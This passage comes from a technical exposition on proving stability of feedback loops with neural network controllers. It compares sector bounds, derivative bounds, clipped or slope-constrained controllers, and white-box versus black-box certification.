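The recording must also vary enough that its n + m columns of states and commands are linearly independent. An exactly linear controller cannot produce such data, because its commands are fixed combinations of the states. A tanh network is almost linear near the equilibrium, so a recording made there is nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that data from the closed loop may not be rich enough. An engineer who can disconnect the controller can avoid the problem by choosing the commands for the recording.

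All these methods need more computation as networks grow, because each neuron adds a row to the inequality. Wang and colleagues reduce this computation by dividing the inequality into one condition per layer. Yarbrough and colleagues avoid quadratic constraints altogether by checking a neural Lyapunov function exactly, but their method assumes that the closed loop's equations are continuously differentiable. A tanh controller on a smooth plant satisfies this assumption, while a ReLU controller generally doesn't.

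### Using only bounds on the derivatives

According to Yin and colleagues, Jin and Lavaei's *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* builds quadratic constraints from bounds on the network's partial derivatives. This requires more information about the network than a sector bound, but less than the full set of weights.

Such bounds turn the network into a matrix of uncertain gains. If π(0) = 0, averaging the derivatives along the straight line from 0 to y gives

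π(y) = K(y)·y,

where each entry of K(y) lies between the bounds on the corresponding derivative. The formula holds for measurements of either sign, so it avoids the problem of planes that cross when there are several measurements. It also keeps the sign of each input's effect, which a single Lipschitz constant loses.

With one measurement, bounds on the controller's derivative are the same as bounds on its difference quotient, which match the two-neuron controller's tight sector but not the three-neuron controller's. For u = max(y1, y2), the derivatives with respect to y1 and y2 each lie between 0 and 1, and they are never both 1 at the same point. Bounding each derivative separately leaves out that second fact, so the bounds also allow u = y1 + y2. The proof using these bounds fails at δ = 0, as the sector test does, while the proof using neuron sectors works up to δ = 0.5.

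Derivatives can also help predict performance. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) use the mean value theorem and linear approximation to describe the controller. They then apply IQCs and Lyapunov theory to bound how far the loop can stray from a reference model known to be robust. They test the method on a single-joint robot arm and the Apollo lander.

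### Controllers that stay in a sector by design

A designer can avoid the problem of finding a sector by building the controller so that it can't leave a chosen one. The simplest way is to clip the command. For a nonnegative measurement y, replace the network's command with

min(max(π(y), γ1·y), γ2·y).

Clipping keeps the controller's output in the sector [γ1, γ2] whatever the weights are, and even a buyer who can't open the controller can add the clipping between it and the plant. For the controller with the hidden spike at y = 1.5, clipping to the sector [−0.4, −0.2] would limit the command there to −0.3, and the tanks would drain. The clipping needs its own reliable reading of y, and it can make control worse if the network often outputs commands outside the sector. Including the clipping during training reduces this problem.

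Another way is to constrain the network's slopes. A network with one measurement and one hidden ReLU layer can have the form

π(y) = a1·ReLU(y) + a2·ReLU(y − t2) + a3·ReLU(y − t3) + ...,

with 0 < t2 < t3 and so on. Its slope is a1 on the first stretch, a1 + a2 on the second, and a1 + a2 + a3 on the third. If training adjusts these sums directly and a squashing function keeps each between γ1 and γ2, the network stays in the sector throughout training. If γ1 and γ2 have the same sign, the network is also monotone.

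This condition is stricter than necessary. For the sector [−0.4, −0.2], it would exclude the three-neuron controller because of its flat stretch. But with a known slope limit, we can learn much more about a controller from a few queries, as in the monotone tank loop.

When the weights are available, training can enforce stability directly. In *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) use reinforcement learning to train a controller with its own internal state. After a learning step, they move the parameters to the nearest point of a set in which a matrix inequality guarantees exponential stability at a chosen rate. The inequality is not convex in the original parameters, but a change of variables makes it convex, and this change is lossless for linear plants. Stability doesn't depend on the reward, so the reward can take any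 form, such as one that drops to zero after a safety violation.

In *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*, Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025) design a controller for a plant whose equations are partly unknown. They first train a network to approximate the unknown part. The controller then combines a linear feedback, which makes all trajectories of the model approach each other, with a network that compensates for the model's nonlinearities. The real plant converges to a neighbourhood of an equilibrium whose position need not be known in advance. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the trained model's error.

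### Is a black-box view enough?

Markolf and Stursberg (2021) argue in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks* that treating networks only as black boxes is insufficient in control, especially in safety-critical applications. They derive an exact formula for the network's partial derivatives and use it to apply the eigenvalue test at the equilibrium. The method also yields Lyapunov functions for estimating the region of attraction. Their controllers end in sigmoid-type functions, which keep every command within the actuator's limits.

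Inputs and outputs alone cannot prove a sector for a network with real-valued inputs, because no finite set of queries is enough. Looking inside the network can also settle cases that a sector for the whole controller cannot. For the controller u = max(y1, y2), even the tight sector certifies nothing, while two neuron sectors give the exact answer. Neither point is an objection to a sector proof itself. If the sector is correct and the plant passes the test, the loop is stable, and knowing the weights would not make that conclusion more certain.

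The usual arguments for the black-box view are that it is fast, that the proof still holds after retraining and that the weights can stay secret. Speed matters little for a single certificate. The sector tests take microseconds, but Zhang and Xu's method takes only a third of a second for eight states and 32 neurons, and few engineers would accept a worse certificate to save that time. Speed matters more when a program checks thousands of candidate controllers during training, or when the network is too large for the matrix inequality.

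An engineer could repeat the white-box analysis after each retraining, but separate certificates for the old and new weights don't cover switching between them while the plant is running. On the plant 1/(s+1)³, for example, switching between two gains that are each stable on their own made the motion grow without limit. A white-box proof would need one Lyapunov function that works for every version of the controller, including future ones. The positive theorem and the circle criterion already provide a single such function for all controllers in the sector.

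The network's supplier and the plant's owner may each want to keep their information secret. A white-box analysis requires one party to have both the network's weights and either a model of the plant or recordings from it. With a sector, the supplier can compute the two slopes from the weights and disclose only those, and the owner can run the stability test without revealing the plant. The owner then depends on the supplier's slopes being correct, unless the owner clips the commands to the agreed sector.
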